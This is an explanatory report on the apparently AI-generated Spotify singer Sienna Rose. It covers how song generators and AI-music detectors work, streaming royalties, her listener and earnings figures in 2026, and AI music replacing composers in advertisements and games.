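# The AI-generated singer Sienna Rose, and AI music in place of composers in advertisements and games

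## Who Sienna Rose is said to be, and how AI songs are made and sold

Sienna Rose is a neo-soul act on Spotify and other streaming services, and very probably a product of artificial intelligence. The Spotify profile presents a woman who sings soft, jazz-tinged soul. In January 2026, three of the songs were in Spotify's Viral 50, a ranking of songs that are spreading quickly, at the same time, and the pop star Selena Gomez set an Instagram post about the Golden Globes to one of them. Reporters found no concerts or videos, only at least 45 tracks that had appeared in about ten weeks. Deezer, a French streaming service with its own detection software, told the BBC that it had flagged many of the songs and albums as computer-generated. The BBC's article, which FBC News republished as *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026), leaves open the possibility that she is a real singer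 who avoids publicity. According to RouteNote, a company that delivers music to streaming services, no verified performer had come forward as the voice by September 2026.

At the height of her popularity, Sienna Rose had 3.6 million monthly listeners on Spotify, a figure published by mid-March 2026. The number had fallen to about 438,000 when RouteNote checked the same profile in September. Monthly listeners are the different Spotify accounts that have played an artist at least once in the past 28 days, so someone who plays one song out of curiosity after a news story counts as much as someone who listens every day. The number therefore falls about four weeks after curiosity does. Over the same period as her rise and decline, companies began to use generated music in advertisements and games where they would once have hired a composer. The technology is the same, but musicians earn money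 differently from streaming and commissions, and the number of Spotify listeners doesn't measure lost commissions.

### From prompt to recording

A song generator is a program that turns a text description or a set of lyrics into a finished recording with vocals. Suno and Udio are the best-known commercial examples. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, note that both companies released theirs without a technical report, so outsiders cannot be certain how they work. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Step 1.5*, document an open model of similar quality, which listeners ranked between Suno's versions 4.5 and 5 in the developers' own blind comparisons. Suno has since reached version 6, but the open model is still a fair guide to how such a program can work.

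The first problem is the size of a digital recording, which is a list of numbers. A four-minute stereo song at 48,000 samples per second contains about 23 million of them. Developers therefore begin by training two neural networks, an encoder that compresses the recording and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from the compressed version. Training brings the rebuilt sound closer to the original. ACE-Step's encoder produces 25 frames per second of music, each containing 64 numbers, so the four-minute song becomes 6,000 frames. Gong and colleagues call this a 1,920-fold compression, which refers to the reduction in time steps from 48,000 to 25 per second; the quantity of numbers falls about sixtyfold. The generator then works only with this compressed form.

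Next the generator has to learn what music sounds like and which words go with which sounds. ACE-Step's training set held 27 million audio samples, far more than people could describe by hand. The developers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, describe 5 million of them, then used the results to train their own captioning and transcription models. They ran those models over the whole collection and discarded samples whose text matched the audio poorly. It is much less clear where the recordings came from. Modrzejewski and colleagues class both ACE-Step 1.5 and Suno among generators whose training data is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, reports that independent artists and major labels have sued Suno, alleging among other things that it illicitly downloaded music from YouTube. Some disputes between labels and music generators have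 ended in settlements and licences, though Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that such deals are not by themselves proof that musicians consented or were paid fairly.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a compressed recording and have a network learn to remove it, using the caption and lyrics as clues. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it in steps, guided by the text, until what remains is the compressed form of a new song. Other generators work more like a chatbot. MusicGen, an instrumental model from Meta, represents each fiftieth of a second with four entries from fixed tables and predicts them in sequence, which takes 200 predictions for a second of music and 6,000 for a thirty-second clip.

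ACE-Step combines the two methods. Suppose a user types "melancholic piano ballad, female vocals, radio-ready", which Hayward (2026) gives as an example of a Suno prompt in *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In*. In ACE-Step, a language model would first expand this prompt into a plan with the tempo, key, length, order of sections, and lyrics if the user has supplied none. The language model also writes a coarse sketch of the music at five codes per second, or 1,200 codes for four minutes. A diffusion model of about 2 billion parameters then fills in the sound. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of how lyrics-to-song systems represent artists' identities, traces three channels through which the diffusion model receives input. They carry the description, the lyrics, and the vocal or instrumental colour of a reference recording, if the user provides one.

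Finally, the decoder turns the finished description back into a waveform. Decoders that work from heavily compressed material tend to lose high frequencies and blur the stereo image. AI-music detectors, programs that classify a recording by traces in the audio, can look for these flaws. Gong and colleagues sped up generation by cutting the noise-removal steps from 50 to 8, and report producing a four-minute track in about one second on a data-centre chip and a full song in under ten seconds on a consumer graphics card.

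Many developers train the model further to produce results that people prefer or that scoring programs rate highly. Modrzejewski and colleagues list 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026, and the developers of 11 report this extra training. It suits songs because people can hear a garbled lyric or a dull tune more easily than they can define what makes it so. It can also make the songs less varied, which may be partly why listeners so often call AI songs generic.

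The person using the program still chooses the description, writes the lyrics or accepts the program's, and picks which of many attempts to keep. With ACE-Step, a user can also regenerate one bad passage, extract a single instrument, add a new one, or train a small add-on from a few songs so that later results keep to one style. A reference recording can keep the vocal tone the same from song to song, so that a catalogue sounds like one singer. It is unknown how much of this was done for Sienna Rose. RouteNote lists the likely tasks (choosing ideas, editing lyrics, selecting results, making the pictures, marketing the act) only as things that the unidentified operator could have done. Releasing 45 tracks in ten weeks needs no special effort, because at ten seconds a song they take less than eight minutes of computing, which would have left most of the ten weeks for choosing among the results.

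### From upload to royalty

A finished song usually reaches Spotify through a distributor, a company such as RouteNote that delivers recordings from their owners to streaming services. The owner uploads the audio with a title, an artist name and a cover image, and the distributor sends them to many services at once, where the song appears under that artist name. The distributor and the services don't necessarily check that the artist exists or that the uploader has any connection with the artist. Bonk (2026) reported in *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* that a loophole in distribution let uploaders place fake songs on the profiles of real bands and collect the royalties.

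According to 404 Media, both Suno and Udio embed an inaudible digital watermark in the songs they generate, which in theory would make it easy for a streaming service to identify and tag them.

A record label may stand between the maker and the distributor and take part of the income. The BBC found that several of Sienna Rose's songs appeared to credit Broke, an American independent label, but Broke's website did not list her among its signings. Broke had not answered the BBC's questions when the article appeared. A second label, Nostalgic Records, did list her and called her "London-based". The public record does not identify any person who receives the money from her songs.

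A song can be available on a streaming service and still go unheard. Many songs reach listeners through algorithmic recommendation, in which software picks the next song instead of an editor or the listener. The software relies largely on what people with overlapping tastes play and save, and a new track that fits well with a popular singer's songs can reach that singer's audience without any employee having listened to it. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) describes how two albums' worth of psychedelic rock by an AI band appeared in Discover Weekly, the personal playlist that Spotify compiles for each user. One listener wrote on X that Spotify had recommended Sienna Rose within two days of their starting to play Olivia Dean, a British soul singer with a similar sound. This one post establishes that the recommendation happened, but not how often.

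Streaming services differ on whether to recommend AI-generated songs. Spotify says it neither promotes nor punishes songs for how they were made, according to Eastern Eye. Deezer has excluded AI-generated tracks from its algorithmic recommendations since 2025, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). An excluded track can stay in the catalogue for anyone who searches for it, but new listeners won't come across it through those recommendations.

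Streaming services usually don't pay a fixed price per play. Instead, a service sets aside part of its subscription and advertising income and divides it according to each owner's share of all plays. Part of the money goes to the owner of the recording and part to the owners of the composition. Labels, distributors and publishers take what their contracts allow before musicians are paid.

Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for a month in which its users play songs 250 million times. Each thousand plays earns $4, so a track with a million plays earns $4,000, whether a band spent a year on it or a program produced it in ten seconds. If AI tracks take 5 million of those plays, their owners collect $20,000 and the other owners divide the remaining $980,000. The result is nearly the same if the 5 million plays are added to the original 250 million, because the rate falls to about $3.92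 per thousand and the other owners lose about $19,600. They avoid the loss only if the AI songs attract enough new subscribers to enlarge the $1 million pool.

This is why *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper on Spotify and cultural labour, objects that publishers of AI music can earn the same revenue as human artists for a fraction of the production cost. Streaming fraud, the use of automated plays to collect royalties, is profitable because false plays draw on the same pool as real ones.

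The $4 rate in the example is close to the rate used in published estimates. Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* reports a calculation by Kapwing, an AI-based editing platform, that the ten highest-earning AI acts on Spotify had made about $2.38 million from 595 million streams, or $4 per thousand. Kapwing's figure for the highest earner, a blues act called Enlly Blue, is $380,000 from 95 million streams, which is the same rate. The match suggests that Kapwing multiplied play counts by a flat rate. Its totals are useful for scale but should not be read as records of payment, and the uploader's share after deductions could be a good deal smaller.

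### AI tracks, AI help and invented singers

"AI music" covers several things, and people arguing about Sienna Rose often switch between them. A fully AI-generated track is a recording whose vocals and instruments all came from a song generator, no matter who wrote the prompt or the lyrics. A human recording made with AI help has people singing or playing on it, with software doing part of the work, such as mixing the tracks or suggesting a melody. An AI persona is an artist identity, with a name, a face and a biography, that represents no real person. A persona could in principle be credited with any kind of music, because the term describes the supposed artist rather than the audio.

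The R&B act Xania Monet is a persona with a known human author. JIPEL identifies the author as Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics and uses Suno to generate the vocals and instrumental parts. The recordings count as fully AI-generated, but Jones can answer questions about the lyrics. The act signed a $3 million deal with Hallwood Media in September 2025. BOI WHAT, another of the big earners on Kapwing's list, lays AI-generated vocals in SpongeBob's voice over a human artist's metalcore recordings, so those tracks are only partly AI-generated.

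A song can also change category when the artist re-records it. "Run", by the British dance act Haven, first came out with a vocal that the BBC attributed to an AI clone of the singer Jorja Smith. Streaming services removed it after record-industry bodies alleged that it infringed copyright. Haven then re-recorded it with human vocals, and that version entered the UK Top 10.

Deezer's flag suggests that Sienna Rose's recordings are AI-generated, while the lack of concerts and interviews suggests that she is not a real person. Either claim could be true without the other, since a real woman could release generated songs under her own name, and a session singer's work could be released under an invented identity. In this case both look likely. Releases under the name first showed a white, red-haired singer-songwriter, later a brunette, and then the Black R&B singer who became popular, after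 which the earlier versions disappeared from most services. The debut date is also uncertain. VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose* puts the first single, "Light on My Skin", in February 2024, while other accounts begin with a six-song release in September 2025.

The distinction also matters for labelling, because a service can label the recording, the artist or both. Spotify puts its "AI Persona" badge, described in *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026), on the artist's profile. Listeners can learn from such a badge that the singer is invented, but not whether a human played the guitar.

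### Music for advertisements and games

Streaming is a minor source of income for many composers, who sell music to companies for uses such as advertisements, games, films and programmes. Commissioned music is written to order for one such use. Library music, also called production music, is ready-made music that a buyer licenses from a catalogue. A buyout is a single fee for all or most of the rights in a piece, after which the composer receives little or nothing more. Performance royalties are payments for broadcasting a piece or performing it in public. Collecting societies gather them from broadcasters, venues and other users and pass them on to composers and publishers.

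How much harm a generator does depends on which of these it replaces. An agency that generates music for a television advertisement instead of commissioning it may save the fee, and the composer also loses any performance royalties from the broadcasts. If the agency would otherwise have used a library, the loss is one licence for a piece that other customers can still license. With a buyout, there may have been no later income to lose. Playing a game at home does not generally count as a public performance, so game composers depend more on the upfront fee, which a studio avoids by generating the music itself.

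AI music for advertisements and games needs no persona or audience that seeks it out, because the company chooses what viewers and players hear. ACE-Step 1.5 can produce anything from a short loop to a ten-minute piece, convert a vocal track into background music, and build a full arrangement around a single motif, all of which are everyday needs in advertising and games. This music has no chart or listener count, and outsiders cannot count the commissions lost to it if companies do not disclose how they got their music.

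Copyright gives buyers a reason for caution that matters less to an anonymous uploader on Spotify. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. According to JIPEL, music without meaningful human input is unlikely to receive copyright protection, although how much input is enough remains an open question. An advertiser that generates its signature tune from a one-line prompt might be unable to stop a competitor from using it. Hiring a composer to write or substantially rework the piece would reduce that risk, but the advertiser would save less money.

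## Counts of listeners, streams, chart places and earnings

Spotify shows an artist's current monthly listeners on the profile page but doesn't give outsiders past figures. The public knows the size of Sienna Rose's audience from numbers that reporters copied down, some of them in undated articles. Spotify also shows the total plays of an artist's most popular songs. These totals rise as people listen, so they help to put the undated articles in order.

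### Monthly listeners from January to September 2026

The earliest useful count of Sienna Rose's listeners is 2.7 million, in Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50*, from about 14 January. A week later the count was over 3.2 million, according to *Is your new favourite singer AI?* (2026), a Straits Times report reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The highest count with a firm date is over 4.2 million on 29 January, in Handy's *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music* (2026). Handy was writing for Pex, a company that sells AI-music detection, but there is little reason to doubt the figure because a listener count on a public page is easy to check.

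The 3.6 million usually quoted as her peak was not her highest figure. It appears in TechRadar's *‘We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners’*, an undated article that was online by 18 March. TechRadar describes three songs as in the Viral 50 at the time of writing, which suggests the figure dates from late January, when the number was rising, though it could also date from when the number was falling.

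Three more listener counts have no firm date. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists*, a distributor's commentary from about February, quotes a TikTok post that gave 3.4 million. Rude Vulture's *AI Artist Goes Viral Until Fans Realize She Never Existed* gives over 3.5 million listeners, and 7 million plays for her most popular song, "Into the Blue". The Trojan Messenger, a student newspaper, reported "almost 5 million" listeners when the same song had 10 million plays.

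Two dated play counts help date these figures. The Philippine news site Inquirer put "Into the Blue" at over 6.5 million plays around 24 January, and Morris (2026), in *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?*, put it at over 12 million on 6 March. The increase averages about 134,000 plays a day. At that rate, the song would have reached 7 million in the last week of January and 10 million around 19 February.

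| Date in 2026 | Monthly listeners | Plays of "Into the Blue" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14 January | 2.7 million | | Consequence |
| 21 January | over 3.2 million | over 5 million | The Star |
| About 24 January | about 3 million | over 6.5 million | Inquirer |
| Late January (estimated from plays) | over 3.5 million | 7 million | Rude Vulture |
| 29 January | over 4.2 million | | Handy |
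| January or February | 3.4 million | | iMusician |
| Mid to late February (estimated from plays) | almost 5 million | 10 million | Trojan Messenger |
| 6 March | | over 12 million | Morris |
| By 18 March | 3.6 million | | TechRadar |
| September | about 438,000 | | RouteNote |

The peak was therefore at least 4.2 million. It may have been higher and come in February, but the only evidence for that is one rounded number in a student newspaper. In September, RouteNote wrote that she had briefly approached four million, which is a little low.

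RouteNote's September count is also the latest available. There is no known dated count from her profile between March and September, so anyone who gave 3.6 million as her audience in July 2026 was most likely repeating the earlier number. She could still have had 3.6 million monthly listeners in July, because that figure can fall very far in two months, but the claim would need its own source.

Sienna Rose's listener count grew by 1.5 million in the two weeks after Rolling Stone and Consequence reported, on about 14 January, that she was probably AI-generated. The BBC followed on 17 January. Consequence had predicted that her audience would shrink as more people learned this, as it had for other AI acts. For the count to rise that much, at least 1.5 million accounts must have played her between 14 and 29 January after not playing her in the previous four weeks, or about 100,000 new or returning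 accounts a day. Some of these people were surely curious about the controversy, and others had probably never heard of it and were getting the songs from Spotify's recommendations. The listener count does not distinguish between them.

By September the profile had lost about 90% of the listeners it had on 29 January, so Consequence was right in the end. The Velvet Sundown, an AI rock band that became famous in the summer of 2025, had a similar decline. According to iMusician, the band had over 850,000 monthly listeners within weeks of appearing, and perhaps 1.4 million at one point. It had 123,007 when Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* came out in July 2026.

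*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, argues that AI acts like Sienna Rose follow a general pattern: they get into the charts, earn money for somebody and make headlines, but their fame ends with the news cycle and they do not become stars. Sienna Rose's numbers fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence that audiences abandon AI acts in particular, because many human singers with one viral song also lose most of their listeners within a year. Showing this would require comparing AI acts with human newcomers who had similar success at the same time. It is also unclear whether listeners left by choice or because Spotify recommended the songs less often.

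### How much people listened, and whether they knew

Monthly listener figures count everyone who played an artist at all, while play counts give a rough idea of how much they listened. "Into the Blue" went from 5 million plays on 17 January, when the BBC reported that total, to 12 million on 6 March, an average of about 146,000 a day over 48 days. Since reporters rounded both totals down, the true average could be between 125,000 and 167,000.

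At 146,000 plays a day, Sienna Rose's biggest song got about 4.1 million plays in 28 days. She had roughly 4 million monthly listeners for at least part of that time, so the song averaged about one play a month per listener. This average doesn't show whether her audience was casual. For example, 200,000 people could have played the song ten times each and another 2 million once, while the rest heard only her other songs. The public numbers would be the same if nobody had played it more than twice.

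TechRadar found 3,867 followers on a TikTok account in Sienna Rose's name, about one for every 930 Spotify listeners, although one of the account's videos had 2.3 million views. This suggests that few listeners cared enough to follow her, but the account was unverified and new. The Straits Times had found her earlier Instagram account deactivated in January, and iMusician wrote that her social media presence went back only two weeks, after which a real singer might not have many followers either.

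The counts also don't separate people who knew about the AI allegations from people who didn't. One TikTok user quoted by The Star was "heartbroken" on hearing the theory, while iMusician noticed fans and even other artists still liking and sharing Sienna Rose's posts weeks after the story broke. The people who reacted in these ways had all played the songs, and each counted as one monthly listener.

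iMusician considers it likely that bots produced Sienna Rose's early streams and that Spotify's software then recommended the songs to real listeners. It offers no evidence beyond the speed of her rise. Streaming fraud could explain that speed, but so could a song that suits the recommendation software. Only Spotify has the account-level data that could show whether bots were involved.

### How listeners found the songs

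Many listeners seem to have found Sienna Rose through algorithmic recommendations, often after playing Olivia Dean. The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, reports that many discovered her through Discover Weekly and similar features. The Star quotes a TikTok user who listened to Dean "all the time" and found that AI artists came on when her playlists ended. Spotify's autoplay feature is on by default and, when a playlist ends, continues with songs predicted to suit the listener. An account can therefore count as one of an artist's monthly listeners even if nobody chose the song or paid attention to it.

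These accounts come from people who noticed what was playing and posted about it, so they do not show what share of plays came from recommendations. Spotify gives a breakdown of where an artist's streams come from only to the people who manage the artist's profile, so whoever runs Sienna Rose's profile could easily check.

AI music rarely gets this kind of help. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, studied growth and engagement on Spotify and found that 93% of AI music gets few plays, if any, and that the service rarely recommends it. They describe a "spray and pray" approach, in which people release many songs in several genres and hope that one becomes a hit. The Sienna Rose profile looks like a successful case of this. Whoever ran it released ten albums in four months and tried two other versions of the singer before the third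 found an audience. An AI act can reach an audience as large as her 4.2 million listeners, but a typical one reaches far fewer.

Sienna Rose's best-known publicity came from Selena Gomez, who posted pictures from the Golden Globes on Instagram on 12 January with "Where Your Warmth Begins" as the soundtrack. The post had 1.3 million likes two days later, according to The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist*. Gomez or her team removed the song that week, as questions about Rose spread.

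Gomez's post cannot account for Sienna Rose's whole audience. The singer already had 2.7 million monthly listeners about two days after the post. Even at the pace of the following two weeks, when the profile gained a net 100,000 listeners a day, two days would have added only about 200,000. "Into the Blue", which was not in the post, had passed 5 million plays by 17 January. The size of the post's effect is unknown because there is no published count from just before 12 January. The post probably mattered more for the news coverage, which in turn brought in more listeners.

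Sienna Rose may also have gained listeners through a second AI-assisted act. Stereogum noticed that the album *Honey on the Moon* features Let Babylon Burn, a Norwegian reggae project whose Spotify biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity". Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?* reports that the project had 756,000 monthly listeners and repeats a claim in The Sun that one person is behind both acts. Spotify can list a joint song on both artists' profiles and suggest it to the followers of each, so an operator can use one popular act to launch another. Nobody has shown how many listeners Sienna Rose gained this way.

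### What "in the charts" meant

The three songs in the Viral 50 were "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". Stereogum and Consequence specify the list "Viral 50 – USA", which covers American listeners. iMusician quotes a TikTok post by the South African outlet Newsroom ZA, which reported two songs on the global list. Both counts can be right, because a song can be on both lists and the lists change often.

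Spotify's Viral 50 ranks songs by how fast their plays are growing, while its Top 50 lists rank them by number of plays. A song that jumps from 10,000 plays a day to 100,000 can therefore rank above a hit on the Viral 50 that has stayed at a million for months. The A.V. Club wrote that Sienna Rose had three songs in "the Spotify top 50", which would have been a much bigger achievement. IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* said she had topped the Viral 50 three times, apparently misreading a report that she had three songs somewhere on the list, and Rude Vulture made the same mistake. TechRadar wrote only that she was "nearly topping" the Viral 50.

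The American music magazine Billboard publishes digital sales charts, which rank paid downloads, and airplay charts, which rank songs by radio play. Its other charts combine several kinds of data. Press accounts of Sienna Rose mention no Billboard placing, but other AI acts have appeared on Billboard charts.

DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reported that "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in mid-November 2025. According to the music site New Hit Singles, it also topped the Viral 50. Buying a song takes more commitment than letting it play, but few people still pay for downloads, so a fairly small group of buyers can push a song to the top of a genre's sales chart. It would therefore be misleading to call "Walk My Walk" "the number one country song in America".

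Xania Monet, the R&B act whose lyrics Telisha Jones writes, had singles on Billboard's gospel and R&B charts. According to Morris, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" made her the first AI artist to chart on Billboard. Kapwing also credits her with the first debut by an AI artist on an airplay chart. The airplay placing differs in kind from anything Sienna Rose achieved, because a song gets on the radio only if someone at a station or network schedules it. Radio play is weak evidence of how many listeners wanted to hear the song, but it shows that people in the business were willing to broadcast it.

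In May 2026 an AI-generated track displaced the South African singer Tyla from number one on Billboard's Afrobeats chart, according to *Dream machine*. The essay attributes an unusual share of this success, and of Breaking Rust's, to automated streaming traffic. If that is right, the placings reflect weaknesses in the charts more than public taste. Outsiders cannot check the claim without traffic data from the streaming services. Some chart compilers have started to consider how a song was made as well as how well it did, and in January a song by the AI act Jacub lost its place on a Swedish chart.

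Kapwing's count of "chart entries" is also easy to misread. It counts appearances on the charts of Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer, YouTube Music and Amazon Music, and one song can appear on several services and in several countries at once. Kapwing gives Xania Monet 420 entries and King Willonius, a comedian who makes songs with AI, 500. Paste Magazine reported the second figure as more than 500 charting tracks.

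### What Kapwing's estimates cover

Kapwing sells AI editing software, so it has a commercial interest in stories about people who make money with AI. By its own account, it estimated the earnings from play counts rather than payment records. It took a list of popular AI acts from a database called AiMCharts and looked up their lifetime plays on Songstats, a tracking service. It multiplied Spotify streams by $0.004, which it calls the industry average, and YouTube views by $2.12 per thousand.

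Paste Magazine reported that Spotify's ten highest-earning AI acts made $2.38 million over their lifetimes on the service, an average of $238,000 each. Kapwing puts 15 acts above $100,000 and more than 100 others above $10,000. 404 Media reports that an independent tracker of AI artists estimates earnings of $5.7 million a year. That total is hard to compare with Paste's because it covers more acts and only a single year.

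Neither Kapwing's article nor Paste Magazine's mentions Sienna Rose among the top ten, so none of the $2.38 million can be assigned to her. She might still have earned about $100,000, which takes 25 million streams at Kapwing's rate. Handy wrote in January that her releases had more than 20 million streams, which must be a combined total, since her biggest song had about 7 million then. She had probably passed 25 million by the end of February. That would make her one of the better-paid AI acts, though far behind the highest earner, Enlly Blue, with 95.2 million.

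The list also includes BOI WHAT, whose tracks are only partly AI-generated and have earned an estimated $342,400 on Spotify. Kapwing could not establish how another act on the list, the producer Don Bnnr, uses AI. The $2.38 million therefore includes earnings from tracks that are not fully AI-generated.

A flat rate also assumes that every play is genuine. Kapwing estimates that Masters of Prophecy, a synth-rock act made with Suno, has earned $652,375 from YouTube. It also quotes researchers Ryan Broderick and Adam Bumas, who found the channel's growth suspicious. The channel's subscriber count had jumped from under 300 to over 100,000 within one day, although it had posted nothing new. The jump is a reason to treat the act's other numbers with care, but it doesn't show that the income figure is false, because it was in subscribers rather than views.

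### Did she earn £2,000 a day?

Geo News wrote that Sienna Rose had earned £2,000 a day from streams. Its article draws on the Daily Mail and The Sun and gives no calculation. The Lagos Review's *Is your new favourite singer even real?* gives £2,000 a week. Presumably one figure is a copying error, or the two figures cover different periods.

Two published rates can be used to test the claim. One is Kapwing's $0.004 a stream, and the other comes from SeatPick, a ticketing company that estimated the 2025 earnings of AI acts on Spotify. Digital Journal's table of the results lists an act called Obscurest Vinyl with £15,116.97 from 5,557,709 streams, or £0.00272 each. The act directly above it has exactly the same rate, so SeatPick, like Kapwing, seems to have multiplied plays by a fixed price.

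Sienna Rose would have needed about 735,000 streams a day to earn £2,000 a day at SeatPick's rate, or 675,000 at Kapwing's rate, with a pound worth about $1.35. "Into the Blue" was getting about 146,000 a day, roughly a fifth of either total. Her other songs would have had to supply the remaining 530,000 to 590,000 or so.

Her other songs were popular, but probably not that popular. If all her releases together had 20 million streams when "Into the Blue" had a little over 7 million, the whole catalogue had about 2.8 times as many plays as that song. At that ratio, the catalogue would have had about 410,000 streams a day from 17 January to 6 March. The fastest growth on record was in the week from 17 to 24 January, when "Into the Blue" gained about 1.5 million plays, and the catalogue would have had 600,000 streams a day at the same ratio.

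| What is counted | Streams a day | At SeatPick's rate | At Kapwing's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Into the Blue", 17 January to 6 March | 146,000 | £400 | £430 |
| All songs, 17 January to 6 March (estimated) | 410,000 | £1,100 | £1,200 |
| All songs, 17 to 24 January (estimated) | 600,000 | £1,600 | £1,800 |
| Needed for £2,000 a day | 675,000 to 735,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

So £2,000 is conceivable for her best days but too high as an average, even for her most popular weeks. The estimate also doesn't deduct any label's or distributor's share.

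The Lagos Review's figure of £2,000 a week is quite believable as an average up to mid-January. "Into the Blue" collected its first 5 million plays over about 16 weeks, from late September to mid-January. At SeatPick's rate, this is about £850 a week for the song and, with the same ratio as before, about £2,400 a week for the whole catalogue. The figure would be much too low for the weeks that followed, when "Into the Blue" alone was earning more than £2,000 a week.

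By September her income had presumably shrunk with her audience. If the remaining 438,000 listeners played her songs as often as the average listener had in the winter, they would produce about 45,000 streams a day, worth about £120. Both figures could be higher, because people who stay with an artist for eight months tend to be the most frequent listeners.

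## Technical and circumstantial evidence that the songs are AI-generated

### What Deezer said

The best public evidence of how Sienna Rose's songs were made comes from Deezer's detection software. Deezer told TechRadar that "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums" on its service "are detected and clearly tagged as AI-generated". Its January statement to the BBC was less precise, referring to "many of her albums and songs".

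Both statements cover only part of her catalogue, but TechRadar wrote that Deezer had flagged all of her content and that the music was "completely AI-generated". IBTimes UK implied in its headline that Deezer had flagged the Viral 50 songs, although neither statement names a song. The A.V. Club said in its headline that the artist "doesn't exist", but audio analysis cannot show that.

Deezer did not explain why the remaining albums had no tag. Its software may have missed them, or whoever made them may have used a different program or recorded some parts with musicians. Deezer also did not say how many songs on an album must be flagged before it tags the album.

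Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a senior research scientist at Deezer, described Deezer's detection method in the BBC article that FBC News republished. A song generator introduces small errors as it adds the layers and instruments. People can't hear these errors, but "a few mathematical operations" make them easy to find. The errors also form a "unique signature" for each program, so Deezer can tell which software produced a song. The published statements don't identify the program Deezer found for Sienna Rose.

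Handy, writing for Pex, a second detection company, published results for five of Sienna Rose's songs: "Into the Blue", "Hold Me Where I Mend", "Breathe Again", "Falling Slow" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". Pex's software classified all five as made by AI, most likely with Suno. This partly supports the claim about the Viral 50, because two of the five songs were on that list. But Pex was advertising a new product, and it published no error rates, confidence scores or results for comparable human singers. Its software may also look for the same traces as Deezer's, in which case both could misclassify the same recording.

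The BBC article connects Deezer's signature with a hiss that listeners noticed in some of the songs, and attributes the hiss to the white noise from which generators start. It seems to confuse the hiss with the signature. Meseguer-Brocal was describing errors that nobody can hear, and the research behind Deezer's software traces them to a later step, when the decoder turns the compressed music back into sound.

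### Why a decoder leaves peaks in the spectrum

Songs from one AI music program vary in style with the prompt, but they usually pass through the same decoder. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin therefore built a detector based on traces of the decoder rather than on the music. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), which the three Deezer researchers wrote with Kamil Akesbi, explains where those traces come from.

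A decoder turns a small number of values per second into the 48,000 samples per second of a finished recording. Many decoders do this in several steps, each of which multiplies the number of values by a whole number called the stride. Each step is usually a "deconvolution", which inserts zeros between the existing values and then blends neighbouring values using a short row of weights learned in training.

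A step that receives 6,000 values per second and has a stride of 8 inserts seven zeros after each value, which gives 48,000 values per second. If the input is a row of ones, the result is a one followed by seven zeros, repeated 6,000 times a second like a regular click. This click has energy at 6,000 Hz and at its multiples of 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 Hz. A recording with 48,000 samples per second cannot hold frequencies above 24,000 Hz. The steady level of the original ones adds a peak at 0 Hz, making five evenly spaced peaks. In general, a step with stride *k* and an input of *f* values per second puts peaks at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on up to half of *kf*.

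With real music, the values inside a decoder usually have an average above or below zero, because some layers add a fixed amount to every value and others replace negative values with zero. This average behaves like the row of ones in the example. The blending that follows could in principle remove the peaks, but a row of three, five or seven weights can only change the spectrum gradually from one frequency to the next, so a narrow peak usually remains.

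When a decoder increases the number of values in several steps, the later steps copy the peaks from the earlier ones. Encodec, the decoder in Meta's MusicGen, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the number of values by 320. In the version that produces 48,000 samples per second, this puts a peak every 150 Hz, or 161 peaks from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, not on the music used to train the network. The researchers checked this by training DAC, another open decoder, twice on one music collection with different random starting values and once on each of two others. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies every time, with slightly different heights. A company therefore can't remove them by training on better data. This also explains how a signature can identify a particular program, though two programs with the same decoder design would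 presumably leave the same signature.

The researchers find the peaks in a song by averaging its spectrum over the whole recording. The changing notes blur into a smooth curve, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies. The software subtracts the curve and keeps what stands out above it, normally between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz, where the melody interferes less. A simple statistical model with about 10,000 weights then classifies the song by whether this pattern resembles that of a known generator. A competing neural network with similar scores has about 20 million weights.

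Suno and Udio keep their designs secret, so the researchers could not check whether the peaks in those songs are where the theory predicts. They found a clear pattern for Suno and a fuzzier one for Udio, although the software still recognised songs from the Udio version it was trained on.

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-Music Detection*, their code page, that Deezer's working product adds several layers to this method and that its results can differ significantly from the published ones. Nobody outside Deezer can measure the error rate of the software that flagged Sienna Rose, so the published tests are the nearest available guide.

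### How often the published methods are right

If the human songs in a test are mostly classical and the AI songs mostly pop, a detector can score well just by recognising classical music. Afchar and colleagues avoided this problem in their first experiment by passing each of 25,000 human tracks through nine versions of different encoders and decoders. The rebuilt copies had the same music and file quality as the originals, so the decoder's effect on the audio was the only difference their neural network could learn. The network classified 99.8% of short excerpts correctly. It also correctly classified 99.9% of 2,500 excerpts from 50 songs that MusicGen had generated from text prompts.

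The peak-finding method did about as well on commercial programs. It correctly classified 99.97% of human tracks and between 99.9% and 100% of tracks from three versions of Suno, two of which were not in its training data. It also identified every track from the version of Udio it had trained on, but only 39.83% from another version, perhaps because the company had changed its decoder. The human and AI tracks in this test came from different collections, so differences between the collections may have raised the scores.

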